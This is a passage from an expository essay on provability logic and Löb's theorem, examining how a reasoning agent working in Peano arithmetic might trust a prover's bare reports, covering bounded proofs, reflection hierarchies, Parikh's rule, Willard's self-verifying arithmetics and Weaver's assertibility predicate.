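The length of this argument depends only on n and A, so if n is small, the agent could accept a lemma whose proof fills a million pages. The agent would have to trust that the prover states n correctly, which is an empirical matter, like its trust that the display shows only proved sentences. Logicians developed these results to compare the strength of theories, so using them to accept reports is an extrapolation.

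PA cannot carry out this argument for all n at once. Step 3 uses induction on a statement that contains Trₙ, so the induction axiom it needs is more complex than the ones whose soundness it establishes. The complexity of the required induction grows without bound as n increases. If a single PA proof covered every n, it would use only finitely many axioms, and some fragment of PA would contain them all. That fragment would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. Goodstein's theorem is similar. PA proves that for each starting number it has a proof that the sequence reaches 0, but Gadsby shows that no finite fragment suffices for all of these proofs.

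The sentence G(10) also shows why the bound matters. The short proof of □G(10) doesn't limit the complexity of the proof that exists, because if G(10) is false, the proof with a small code could be any proof at all. If the agent could quickly show that G(10) had a proof in some simple fragment, the fragment's soundness would yield a short proof of G(10).

Artemov draws a more controversial conclusion from the same construction. He defines a computable procedure that takes any number x and produces a PA proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and he shows that PA proves the procedure always works. In his view, this means PA proves its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert intended. He argues that the usual formula ¬□(0 = 1) is stronger because its "for all x" also covers the infinite elements of non-standard models. He also says the result removes a supposed barrier to AI systems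 that verify themselves. Gadsby, who studies the same procedures, declines to take a side.

One of Artemov's own examples makes his conclusion harder to accept. Another procedure checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the procedure writes out the calculation showing this. If x does, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove whatever is required. PA proves that this procedure always works too. Artemov rules it out because it is not based on a genuine argument for consistency, and replies that the traditional approach also needs informal judgement to exclude trick definitions such as Rosser's.

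However one settles that dispute, neither procedure helps an agent that has only been told that a proof exists. Each procedure needs a particular number to work on, and the agent knows only that some number codes a proof of A. To use the lemma, it still needs PA's consistency as a single general statement.

### A bound on the length of the proof

Now suppose the display shows A with a limit on the length of the proof. We write □ₙA for "A has a proof of at most n characters". For any particular n, PA proves □ₙA → A. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a proof in PA could in principle go through them all and apply explicit reflection to each. The length of the proof of □ₙA → A matters, because if it is longer than the prover's own proof, the agent might as well ask for the printout.

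Pavel Pudlák studied this question for the case where A is 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□ₙ(0 = 1) means that PA has no contradiction provable in n characters. Checking every string would take a number of steps exponential in n. In 1986 Pudlák showed that PA has proofs of this sentence whose length is at most polynomial in n. They use truth formulas like those above, since a proof of n characters cannot contain a formula with more than n quantifiers. He also showed that any proof of the sentence in PA must have length at least n raised to some fixed positive power. Harvey Friedman had found a similar lower bound earlier.

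Pudlák's theorem concerns consistency, but the same method should give proofs of □ₙA → A of similar length for other sentences A. If so, a limit on length is much less useful to the agent than a limit on complexity. The guarantee for proofs of up to a million characters might easily be more than a million characters long. The agent could make up for some of that length by using one guarantee for many reports. But for proofs of astronomical length, the guarantee is also too long to write out, at least when the agent wants it to cover every sentence, including 0 = 1.

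### Löb's theorem with bounded proofs

A designer might hope to avoid proving a new guarantee for each length by proving a single theorem that covers them all. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows what this would involve. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. For example, the pump might come with a series of routines, and p(k) might state that routine number k never returns 100 or more. The designer would like PA to prove

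for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k).

The agent could then accept a report about routine k whenever the proof had at most k characters. But by Critch's theorem, if PA proves this general guarantee, then PA already proves p(k) for every k beyond some number, so the reports are unnecessary in all but finitely many cases. The pump example is not in Critch's paper, but the theorem applies to it directly.

The proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. Critch supposes that PA allows binary numerals and abbreviations, and he expects that in a realistic system the length needed to prove "this is a proof" grows in proportion to the length of the proof in question. Let m be the square root of k, rounded down.

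1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula L(k) that is equivalent to □ₘL(k) → p(k).
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most m characters. Combining it with a proof that it *is* such a proof gives a proof of p(k). The total length is a fixed multiple of m, plus a fixed multiple of the number of digits in k, so for large k it is less than k.
3. By the hypothesis, p(k) is then true. So for large k, □ₘL(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to L(k).
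4. Steps 1 to 3 form a single proof that covers all large k. To apply it to a particular k, one adds little more than the digits of k. For large k the result is shorter than m characters, and PA can prove this, so it proves □ₘL(k).
5. By steps 3 and 4, p(k) is true for every large k.

Under the same assumptions, the limit on the prover's proofs can be k or any other computable function of k that grows faster than the number of digits in k. The theorem would fail with a fixed limit, because a statement about a large enough k would not fit within the limit and the guarantee would hold trivially.

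Pudlák's lower bound is consistent with this. If one PA proof covered ¬□ₙ(0 = 1) for every n, applying it to a particular n would add only about as many characters as n has digits, so for large n the resulting proof would be far shorter than his theorem allows. The agent can therefore have a guarantee for any length it chooses, but it has to prove each one separately, and the proofs get longer as the length increases.

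Critch makes constructive use of the theorem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. When two copies play each other, each seems to be waiting for the other, and Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave the right answer with a valid argument at first. For large k, they cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that they do. The program's code guarantees that if p(k) has a short enough proof, then p(k) is true, because finding the proof makes each copy cooperate. PA can prove this guarantee from the code, and bounded Löb's theorem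 then gives p(k). The agent with the pump has no such guarantee, because whether R stays below 100 does not depend on anyone finding a proof.

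## Believing the prover by changing the agent's axioms or logic

The agent cannot in general infer A from □A because its designers had it reason in PA. They could add an axiom or a rule of inference that might allow this step. More drastically, they could give the agent an arithmetic or a logic too weak for Löb's proof to work.

### Adding the soundness of PA

The simplest change is to make every sentence of the form □A → A an axiom, where □ still means provability in PA. Yudkowsky called the resulting system PA+1 in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, a LessWrong post of 19 August 2008. Suppose the agent reasons in PA+1 and the prover stays in PA. When the display shows A, the agent has □A from its observations and □A → A from its axioms, so it concludes A and starts the pump. Anyone who believes that PA is sound should accept the new axioms, because they are all true if PA is sound.

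For the pump, the agent needs only one new axiom, ¬□(0 = 1), because the consistency of PA is enough to get from □A to A. The same axiom is enough for any lemma that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. It is not enough in general for a lemma such as "routine R finishes on every input", because no finite run shows that a program will never stop. For those lemmas the agent needs more of the schema.

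Weaver uses a stronger form of the schema, in which A may contain variables for numbers. This form lets the agent go from "for every n, PA proves that n has the property" to "every n has the property", as quantified belief requires. The agent can then prove Goodstein's theorem, because PA proves that every starting number has a PA proof that its sequence reaches 0.

The difficulty returns when the engineers also upgrade the prover to PA+1, just as it did for two machines in set theory. The display now means that PA+1 proves A, but the agent's new axioms only let it infer A from the fact that PA proves A.

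### One level after another

The designers can repeat the step. For any system T, let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T. T+2 is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. T+ω contains the axioms of T+n for every natural number n. They can continue with T+ω+1, which adds the soundness schema for T+ω, and with T+α for larger ordinals α.

If T is PA, an agent in PA+5 can accept bare reports from provers in PA and in PA+1 through PA+4, but not in general from another machine in PA+5. So if the agent can use the prover's bare reports, the prover cannot use the agent's, and in a joint project one of the two machines would always have to ask for the full proof.

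A sequence of machines in this hierarchy, each able to accept bare reports from the next, must end. From PA+5, each step leads to a smaller number, so there are at most five steps. An agent in PA+ω can choose a prover at any finite level, such as PA+1000 or PA+1,000,000, but then at most that many steps remain. Sequences that start higher up must also end, because the ordinals are well-ordered, which means that no sequence of them can decrease forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents that approve one another without falling below a given strength, but outside this hierarchy, and Weaver says their constructions have a "nonstandard flavor".

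If two machines both reason in PA+ω, the agent can use any lemma A the prover has proved, provided the prover displays a suitable number n next to A. Two machines in PA+5 cannot do this for every lemma. Every proof in PA+ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in PA+n for some n, which the prover can read off the proof. Once the agent sees n, it can use the axiom "if PA+n proves A, then A". Its own argument then uses an axiom of PA+(n+1), so if it passes A on, it has to show a higher number. Without the number, the agent knows only that A is provable at *some* finite level, and it cannot conclude A. For two machines in PA, a bound on the complexity of the induction axioms serves the same purpose, but the agent has to prove the soundness of each fragment, whereas PA+ω includes the soundness of each level as an axiom.

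Alan Turing studied a hierarchy of this kind in the 1930s. *Ordinal Logics and Gödel Sentences* (2005) sets out a version in which each level adds the Gödel sentence of the level below, and the levels continue through all the recursive ordinals, which are the ordinals whose order a computer program can describe. A Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that its system is consistent, so even adding this one sentence at each level would give the agent what it needs for the pump.

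But going higher does not make it easy for the agent to get new lemmas. Beyond the finite levels, the axioms depend on the program that describes the ordinal, and different programs for the same ordinal can give different theorems. Turing found that for any true sentence of the same logical form as A, some program for level ω+1 makes the sentence provable. The agent would have to recognise the right program, which in general is as hard as finding out whether the lemma is true.

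### A system that asserts its own soundness

One might try to replace the whole hierarchy with one system that includes its own soundness schema. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein calls this system PA\*, which consists of PA and, for every sentence A, the axiom "if PA\* proves A, then A". The technique behind the diagonal lemma makes this apparently circular definition legitimate. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) describes the same device for consistency, where one adds to a system the sentence "no contradiction follows from this system together with this sentence".

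PA\* is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, since it proves "if PA\* proves A, then A" for every A and therefore proves every A. There is also a short direct proof. Let □\* denote provability in PA\*, and let G be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to ¬□\*G.

1. □\*G → G. This is one of the soundness axioms.
2. □\*G → ¬□\*G. This follows from line 1 and the equivalence.
3. ¬□\*G. A sentence that implies its own negation is false.
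4. G. This follows from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. □\*G. Line 4 is a theorem of PA\*, so D1 applies.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The derivation uses self-reference, the soundness axiom for G, and D1. It does not use D2 or D3, so giving up either condition would not make PA\* consistent.

PA+1 is harmless while PA\* proves everything, even though both appear to add the same true statement to PA. Yudkowsky's post explains the difference with calculators. An ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3. A second calculator computes what the first would display, and also gets 5. A third displays whatever it itself displays when someone enters 2 + 3, so any answer would be correct. PA+1 is like the second calculator, because its new axioms are about PA, which is defined without them. PA\* is like the third, because its new axioms are about a system that includes them, so our confidence in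 PA gives us no reason to believe them.

Work on machines that know things has found a related trade-off. By a standard result, an idealised machine capable of logic, arithmetic and self-reflection cannot know which program generates its own knowledge. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, observes that the proofs always assume the machine also knows that whatever it knows is true. He constructs a machine that knows its own code but does not know that its knowledge is true. Timothy Carlson had earlier described a truthful machine that knows that its knowledge is true and that it is some program, but not which one.

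Carlson's machine would not help much in the pump room. To recognise the prover as an equal, the agent has to know which system the prover uses and that its own system is the same. An agent that did not know its own program might accept in general that what it knows is true, but it could not tell that the prover was a copy of it.

### A rule in place of an axiom

Instead of an axiom, the designers could add a rule of inference that allows the agent to infer A once it has proved □A. Rohit Parikh studied this rule in 1971. It looks almost the same as the soundness schema, and people confuse the two. For example, a reader of Fallenstein's post suggested adding the rule "if PA proves that PA proves S, then S" and identified the result with Yudkowsky's PA+1. But PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, while adding the rule to PA yields no new theorems, provided PA is sound.

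The argument starts with the first use of the rule in a proof. Every earlier line is a theorem of PA, so PA proves □A. Since PA is sound, □A is true, which means that PA proves A. The new line, A, is therefore also a theorem of PA, and the same argument applies to each later use of the rule.

The rule can make proofs enormously shorter, though. With Parikh's rule, one more line turns the short proof of □G(10) from the previous section into a proof of G(10). The example also works with other fast-growing functions in place of the tower of twos. Parikh showed that no primitive recursive function bounds the saving, and the primitive recursive functions include powers, towers of powers and functions that grow much faster. An agent with the rule would no longer have Weaver's problem of reflective trust.

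Assuming only that PA is consistent, rather than sound, would not be enough here. We saw that PA stays consistent when we add the false axiom □(0 = 1), an example that praatika (2006) also gives in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*. With the rule, we can derive 0 = 1 from that axiom, so the system becomes inconsistent.

PA also cannot prove that the rule is harmless. To do so, it would have to prove □□A → □A for every A, meaning that anything provably provable is provable. This is the instance of the soundness schema for □A, so by Löb's theorem PA can prove it only if PA proves □A. When A is 0 = 1, PA would have to prove its own inconsistency. The designers can see that the rule is safe because they believe that PA is sound, but the agent has to use the rule without a justification of its own.

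The rule is safe only for lines that the agent has proved outright. If the agent could also apply it to a temporary assumption, it could assume □A, use the rule to get A, and discharge the assumption to conclude □A → A. This works for any sentence A, so the agent would have the whole soundness schema. If □ means provability in PA, the result is PA+1. If □ means provability in the agent's own enlarged system, the result is PA\*, and the agent can prove that every action is safe. D1 also applies only to proved lines.

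Weaver draws this distinction for a different notion, "assertible", which means roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. He thinks we should be able to infer A once we have proved that A is assertible. He worries about the corresponding implication, "if A is assertible, then A", because accepting it means trusting all proofs at once, including proofs that use the implication itself. He suggests accepting the rule in stages. Someone who accepts a system without the rule can then accept proofs that use it once, then proofs that use it twice, and so on.

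### A display is neither a theorem nor a supposition

When the display shows A, the agent learns □A from the machine without having proved □A in PA. Parikh's rule in its strict form does not apply, because □A is a premise here and the rule may not be used on premises.

But the agent has good evidence that A is provable and does not intend to withdraw the claim, so it is not merely supposing this for the sake of argument. The designers could extend the rule to let the agent write A whenever it has established □A by observation, while still forbidding the rule under suppositions. The agent would then start the pump. If the prover works as described and PA is sound, every sentence the agent obtains this way is a theorem of PA.

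Löb's theorem does not rule this out. The earlier argument against the agent relied on the deduction theorem, which converts a derivation of A from the premise □A into a proof of □A → A. This conversion fails if the derivation used a rule that is valid for observed facts but not for suppositions. The arrangement is no more arbitrary than the way the agent already treats its own subroutine's results.

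This limitation matters when the agent plans. Before anything appears on the display, the agent may want to know whether waiting an hour for the prover is worthwhile. It can predict that if A appears, it will write down A and start the pump. But it cannot prove that if A appears, the pump is safe, because that requires applying the rule under a supposition. An agent whose plans also need proofs of safety might therefore be unable to justify waiting for a report that it would be willing to use.

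The designers would also have to specify the prover carefully, because the argument for the extended rule assumes a prover that works in plain PA. If the prover had the same rule and watched the agent's display, each machine might write down A because the other had displayed it, although neither had proved it.

### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

The remaining proposals weaken the agent's axioms or logic. Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to systems that can prove the derivability conditions, and D2 and D3 both involve building larger proofs from smaller ones. Under the usual coding, a longer proof has a larger number. PA can always prove that the larger number exists, because it proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product.

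Dan Willard constructed arithmetics that do not prove that every two numbers have a product. In place of addition and multiplication, they use seven basic functions whose values never exceed their largest input, including subtraction, division and logarithm. The systems have a name for every natural number and can verify particular calculations with these functions, but their axioms leave open the possibility that multiplication fails for some very large numbers. This weakness allows each system to have an axiom stating that the whole system, that axiom included, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent.

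A system called IS(PA) has four groups of axioms. The first defines the names of the numbers, the second gives the basic laws and states that any two numbers have a sum, the third carries over a large class of PA's theorems, and the fourth states that IS(PA) has no semantic tableau proof of 0 = 1. A semantic tableau proof breaks down the negation of a theorem until every branch contains a contradiction, and it has no step that applies a previously proved lemma. Willard shows that if PA is consistent, so is IS(PA).

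Willard has to give up more to cover ordinary proofs, in which one can use lemmas. His system ISREF(PA) does not prove that any two numbers have a sum, or even that every number has a successor. He admits that such systems are awkward, but theorems by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay allow little improvement. Pudlák showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves the basic laws of addition and multiplication, including that sums and products always exist. Solovay extended this to systems that may not prove that sums and products always exist, as long as they prove that every number has a successor and prove enough about subtraction and division. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), which brings Willard's results into one framework, gives these theorems as the main reason his systems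 are hard to extend. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) achieves a similar goal with a different construction.

If the agent and the prover both use ISREF(PA), the agent can prove that their common system is consistent. In PA, the consistency of the prover's system was all the agent needed to accept A, but in ISREF(PA) it is not enough. The argument from consistency to A needs a proof that records R's calculation on any input that gives 100 or more. That proof has a larger code than the input, and ISREF(PA) cannot show that a number of that size exists.

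Willard gives ISREF(PA) a replacement called the tangibility reflection principle. If the system proves A, the agent may conclude that A holds for all inputs up to x, as long as some number exceeds x by at least 2. We can see that every number meets this condition, but the agent can prove it only for particular numbers. If the sensors read 4017, the agent can infer from the report that R returns a value below 100 for 4017. It could also have run R on 4017, so the report saves only the running time. The licence "X is safe" depends on all inputs, so the agent cannot derive it this way.

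Willard proves that a consistent system of this kind cannot have the full principle "if A is provable, then A" for all statements of the form "every number has property P", where P is checkable, so better axioms would not close the gap. Such a system can have the principle for statements of the form "some number has property P". Two equal machines in ISREF(PA) could therefore exchange a report that some setting below 100 passes a given test, but not a report that every input is harmless.

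The agent fares better if it works in IS(PA) and the prover works in PA. To carry over PA's theorems, Willard includes the axiom "if PA proves the translation of Φ, then Φ" for each suitable general statement Φ. These axioms are the soundness schema for PA, restricted to statements of this form. The agent can accept A in full from the display after rewriting it in terms of subtraction and division, but it must also be able to show in its weak arithmetic that A makes the pump safe. As with PA+1, the agent relies on a system other than its own.

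### Logics without positive introspection

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) changes the logic of the agent's beliefs and leaves arithmetic unchanged. Philosophers and computer scientists often describe an idealised agent with two operators, K for "the agent knows that" and B for "the agent believes that". The standard axioms for these operators resemble the derivability conditions. *Necessitation*, like D1, lets the agent know or believe every theorem. *Distribution*, like D2, lets it combine what it knows or believes. *Positive introspection*, like D3, means that an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A, and similarly for knowledge.

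If an operator satisfies all three and the agent can consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for that operator. This makes KD45, the most common logic of belief, inconsistent, because it also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The axiom gives "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because the premise is false. By necessitation the agent believes this implication, and by Löb's theorem it then believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom. Ahrenbach says such a logic "crashes", and he shows that this also happens to S5 and S4, two standard logics of knowledge, and to a combined system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann.

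His two replacements both drop positive introspection and keep necessitation and distribution. Both also leave out the axiom that an agent that does not believe something believes that it doesn't, because this would bring positive introspection back for belief. Knowledge implies truth and belief, and beliefs are never contradictory. The logics differ in one further axiom:

- In 𝓛𝓢𝓔𝓓ᴿ, an agent believes A only if its beliefs leave open that it knows A.
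- In 𝓛𝓢𝓔𝓓ˢ, an agent believes A only if its *knowledge* leaves open that it knows A. This is a weaker requirement, so the second logic has no theorems that the first lacks.

Ahrenbach calls a logic Löb-safe if, for each operator, one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem fails or the operator permits contradictions. For 𝓛𝓢𝓔𝓓ᴿ, he gives a small diagram of possible situations in which an agent believes something without believing that it believes it, and another in which Löb's theorem fails for belief. 𝓛𝓢𝓔𝓓ˢ is also safe because it is weaker. He also shows that both logics are sound and complete for suitable classes of such diagrams.

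These proofs cover only belief, but the problem arises with knowledge. Both logics have the axiom KA → A and apply necessitation to K. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know G". Each line of the five-line derivation for PA\* still holds with K in place of □\*, so both logics become inconsistent. Dropping positive introspection doesn't prevent this, because the derivation never uses it. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963.

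Ahrenbach could avoid the contradiction by excluding self-referential sentences, but he argues that a logic for human-like agents must allow them. His soundness proof does not help, since the diagrams do not supply a sentence such as G. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) makes a broader complaint about the logic T, which has the axiom KA → A, and about stronger logics. Logicians have long had soundness proofs for these logics, but such a proof gives no assurance if its own premises are inconsistent.

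How we describe the report determines whether the agent can use the lemma in either logic. If the report is that the prover *believes* A, neither logic has an axiom that lets the agent infer A from another machine's belief in A, or even infer "I believe A" from "I believe that I believe A". The agent can consistently believe that the prover is wrong.

If the agent receives a report that the prover *knows* A, it can use the lemma immediately, because whatever anyone knows is true. The agent could do the same in S4 or S5, so this doesn't depend on Löb-safety. An engineer who records the prover's theorems as knowledge assumes that whatever the prover proves is true. This assumption is the soundness schema, which leads to the contradiction above when combined with necessitation and self-reference.

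From the report as it stands, the agent learns that PA *proves* A. Positive introspection then becomes D3, a fact about what PA can prove about its own proofs, so changing the agent's logic of belief doesn't affect it.

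## Acting on a report without believing it

Extra axioms, new rules of inference and weaker logics all change what the agent can conclude. Weaver made a simpler suggestion at the MIRI workshop, which Fallenstein describes in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*. The agent goes on reasoning in PA exactly as before, and the designers relax the condition for acting. The agent may start the pump once it has proved any one of these sentences:

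- X is safe.
- □(X is safe).
- □□(X is safe).

More generally, □ⁿ(X is safe) is a licence for every n, where □ⁿS stands for the sentence S with n boxes in front.

### Licences with several boxes

When A appears on the display, the agent learns □A and derives □(X is safe) by D1 and D2, as before. Under the old rule it had to stop there. Under the new rule □(X is safe) is a licence, so the agent starts the pump, although it has not concluded that A is true or that X is safe. If the prover has shown only that A is provable, and displays □A, the agent learns □□A. It then applies D1 and D2 once more to derive □□(X is safe), which is also a licence.

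Designers who believe that PA is sound can accept the relaxed rule. If □□(X is safe) is true, then PA proves □(X is safe), so □(X is safe) is true, and by the same reasoning X is safe. The agent acts much as it would with Parikh's rule, which lets a reasoner write A after proving □A, except that it never writes "X is safe". With either rule, the designers have to rely on their own confidence that PA is sound, because the agent lacks it.

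### An unknown number of boxes

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same objection when they heard the proposal. The agent now treats a sentence as good enough to act on if it has proved the sentence with any number of boxes in front. A prover that reasons just like the agent would apply the same standard to its display. It would show A after proving A, or □A, or □□A, and so on. The agent then learns only this:

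for some n, □ⁿA.

From this the agent can derive that □ⁿ(X is safe) holds for some n. But each licence has a definite number of boxes, and the agent doesn't know which licence it has, so it cannot start the pump. It would know if the display showed the number of boxes next to A.

Visser and Zoethout (2018) call this kind of provability "fast provability" in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*. It is the same notion as provability with Parikh's rule. To replace the unknown n with 1, the agent would need, among other things, □□A → □A, which PA cannot prove in general, as we saw.

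The designers might add "for some n, □ⁿ(X is safe)" to the list of licences. Fallenstein does not discuss this repair, but Löb's theorem is still an obstacle. An equal prover would adopt the new standard too, and the agent would learn from the display only that PA *proves* "for some n, □ⁿA". To remove the outer "PA proves", the agent would again need an instance of the soundness schema.

In practice, an engineer could add a counter to the display. Fallenstein suggests that the agent may be right to insist on the number, because the number decreases as one follows a chain of reports back to its origin.

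### Either the pump is safe or a proof of its safety exists

Layered licences have another gap, which Weaver calls the problem of disjunctive trust. When Muehlhauser (2014), in *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, interviewed Weaver for MIRI, Weaver described someone who wants to build a spaceship and must first be sure that it will not blow up. The builder can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, is true. The builder can also prove that if the hypothesis is false, then a proof of the ship's safety exists. Writing B for "the ship is safe", the builder has

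B or □B.

Either half would be a licence, but the builder does not know which half holds and so has neither.

The spaceship looks contrived, but an agent with a pump could meet the same problem when it considers waiting for the prover, a plan that was already hard to justify with the extended version of Parikh's rule. (Weaver does not give this example.) The plan is safe if this sentence is true:

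**B:** if A appears on the display, then X is safe.

If A does not appear, B is true because its premise is false. If A does appear, the agent can derive □A, then □(X is safe), and then □B. So it can prove "B or □B" in advance, but it generally cannot prove either one alone, and layered licences do not let it wait.

Unlike naturalistic trust, disjunctive trust can require the agent to act on a sentence that has no proof at all. One example is Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to ¬□G. PA immediately proves "G or □G", because this amounts to "¬□G or □G". But if PA is sound, it proves neither G nor □ⁿG for any n, so searching will never yield one of the layered licences. Anyone who believes that PA is sound can still see that G is true.

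One might tell the agent to ignore boxes altogether, so that "B or □B" counts as "B or B". Weaver shows that this would be disastrous. Let C be the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which states that PA is consistent. PA proves

□C → □(0 = 1),

which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stated inside PA. Without the two boxes it becomes C → 0 = 1, or in other words "PA is inconsistent". Adding a predicate for truth does not help either. If the predicate applies to every sentence of the enlarged system, the system is inconsistent. If it applies only to the old sentences, it does not cover proofs that use the predicate itself.

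General statements also cause trouble. Suppose the pump is safe if Goodstein's theorem is true. As we saw, PA proves that each instance of the theorem has a PA proof, but it does not prove the theorem itself. So □(Goodstein's theorem) is false, and a sound PA will never prove it, even with more boxes added in front. Layered licences don't help here, because they all require a proof of the general statement.

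### A predicate for assertibility

Weaver's fuller proposal gives the agent a new predicate, "is assertible", and attaches the licences to it. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, that justification is a proof in the everyday sense of a conclusive argument, whatever formal system it might be written in. Weaver uses the same box for assertibility and provability, so we write ■A for "A is assertible" to keep them apart.

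The predicate has six axioms, for all sentences A and B and every formula P(n):

1. ■(A or B) ↔ (■A or ■B).
2. ■(A and B) ↔ (■A and ■B).
3. If ■P(n) for some n, then ■(for some n, P(n)).
4. ■(for every n, P(n)) ↔ for every n, ■P(n).
5. ■(A → B) → (■A → ■B).
6. A → ■A.

Goodstein's theorem shows that Axiom 4 fails for provability in PA. Weaver argues in a later paper, *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), that any set of proofs of the separate instances can be combined into a single proof of the general statement. A formal proof with finitely many lines cannot always combine them, but an ideal justification need not be finite in that way.

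Axiom 6, which Weaver calls *capture*, fails for provability too, again because of Goodstein's theorem. Weaver argues that any genuine proof must be recognisable as one, so a proof of A easily becomes a proof that A is assertible. This fits a constructive reading, on which "A → B" means that one can turn any proof of A into a proof of B. Capture also implies that every truth is in principle knowable, which not everyone will accept. *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) adapts Weaver's predicate but keeps capture only for sentences stating that some number has a checkable property. PA also proves A → □A for these sentences. The lemma about routine R is not one of them, because it is about every input.

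The logic is intuitionistic for any sentence B that contains ■, so the agent may not assume "B or not B" or infer B from "not not B". Weaver restricts the logic this way because, if proofs can refer to one another, some claims about assertibility may have no settled truth value. Classical logic still applies to ordinary sentences of arithmetic.

The list does not contain the *release* principle, ■A → A, which Weaver rejects as circular for the reason given earlier. A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows what would go wrong:

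1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible. But by capture L is assertible, which is a contradiction. So L is false, and we have ¬L.
2. By capture, ■(¬L).
3. If we had release, ■L would imply L. Since L is false, L would not be assertible. But that is what L states, so L would be true, and we would have a contradiction.

Classical logic would be nearly as harmful, because it would let the agent assume that L is either assertible or not. If L is assertible, then so is ¬L, and hence so is 0 = 1. If L is not assertible, then L is true, which contradicts line 1, and everything follows from a contradiction. Either way, the agent could prove ■(0 = 1). By axiom 5, it could then prove that any sentence is assertible, including "X is safe". Without excluded middle or release, the argument stops at line 2.

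Löb's theorem also holds for ■, though Weaver does not mention this. It follows quickly because D1 and D3 follow from capture, D2 is axiom 5, and the proof never uses excluded middle. So the agent can prove ■A → A only if it can prove A. Visser and Zoethout call the combination of capture, Löb's theorem and intuitionistic logic iGLC, and study it for formal provability.

### What the enlarged system proves about itself

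Let S be PA, or any extension of PA in the same language with a mechanically checkable set of axioms. Weaver's enlarged system, which we call S■, contains the axioms of S, induction for formulas that contain ■, and the six axioms above. It also has a "jump axiom", which states that all of these axioms are assertible. Its only rule of inference lets the agent infer B from A and A → B.

Weaver's Theorem 3.1 states that S■ proves two sentences:

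- Every theorem of S■ is assertible.
- It is assertible that S■ is consistent.

The proof resembles the ordinary argument that PA is sound, with "assertible" in place of "true". The jump axiom makes the other axioms assertible, and capture makes the jump axiom itself assertible. Axiom 5 (together with axiom 4 for statements about all numbers) ensures that any line inferred from assertible lines is also assertible. Induction on the length of the proof then shows that the last line is assertible. S■ can carry out this argument because its language has a predicate for assertibility.

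The agent proves the sentence about consistency from the fact, seen earlier, that for each number, the system proves that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each statement of this form is therefore assertible. By axiom 4, so is the general statement that no number codes such a proof. This does not contradict Gödel, because S■ proves only that its consistency is assertible, and without release the agent cannot infer from this that S■ is consistent.

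A system can prove that its own theorems are assertible and still be worthless, so we also need to know that S■ does not prove that false sentences are assertible. Theorem 3.2 states that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S■ does not prove A, with or without black boxes in front. Weaver constructs a collection of sentences that count as false, in stages numbered from 0. False sentences of arithmetic are in it from stage 0. A sentence ■B enters at the stage after B. An implication enters at any stage where its conclusion counts as false and its premise does not. Weaver checks that no axiom ever enters the collection and that the rule of inference never derives a sentence in the collection from sentences outside it. A false sentence of arithmetic with k black boxes in front enters at stage k, so it is not a theorem.

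The theorem assumes that S is sound, and consistency would not be enough. Suppose S is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. S is consistent if PA is, but S■ proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore, by Theorem 3.1, derives ■(0 = 1). So the designers still have to believe that the agent's arithmetic is sound, as they did when they first let the agent act on its proofs.

### The box rule

Weaver requires the agent to reason in a system such as PA■, which is S■ with PA for S, and adds a rule about licences:

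**Box rule.** Whenever a sentence A licenses an action, ■A also licenses that action.

Let □ now mean provability in PA■, and suppose the prover also uses PA■. When the lemma appears, the agent has □A, so ■A follows by Theorem 3.1. The agent has a proof that A implies that X is safe, so that implication is assertible by capture, and axiom 5 gives ■(X is safe). By the box rule, the agent may start the pump.

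The argument does not depend on where □A came from, so it also covers reflective trust. If the agent has itself shown that a proof of A exists but is too long to write out, the same steps give it a licence.

In the disjunctive case, the agent has "B or □B". Theorem 3.1 turns this into "B or ■B". Capture turns the left half into ■B, so the agent has ■B either way.

For general statements, the agent starts from "for every n, □P(n)". Theorem 3.1 gives "for every n, ■P(n)", and axiom 4 gives ■(for every n, P(n)). An agent whose pump depends on Goodstein's theorem can therefore act, even though PA cannot prove the theorem.

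Weaver also checks that the rule does not permit too much. The implication □C → □(0 = 1), which ruined the idea of ignoring boxes, does not cause a problem here. Axiom 5 distributes a black box over the two halves of an implication, but the agent has no axiom for the opposite direction, so it cannot obtain ■(C → 0 = 1) this way.

### The unknown number returns

The box rule applies to its own results. Since ■(X is safe) is a licence, so is ■■(X is safe), and so on for any finite number of black boxes. If the prover follows the same standard, it will display A once it has proved ■ᵏA for some k. If the display does not show k, the agent can conclude only that ■ᵏA holds for some k.

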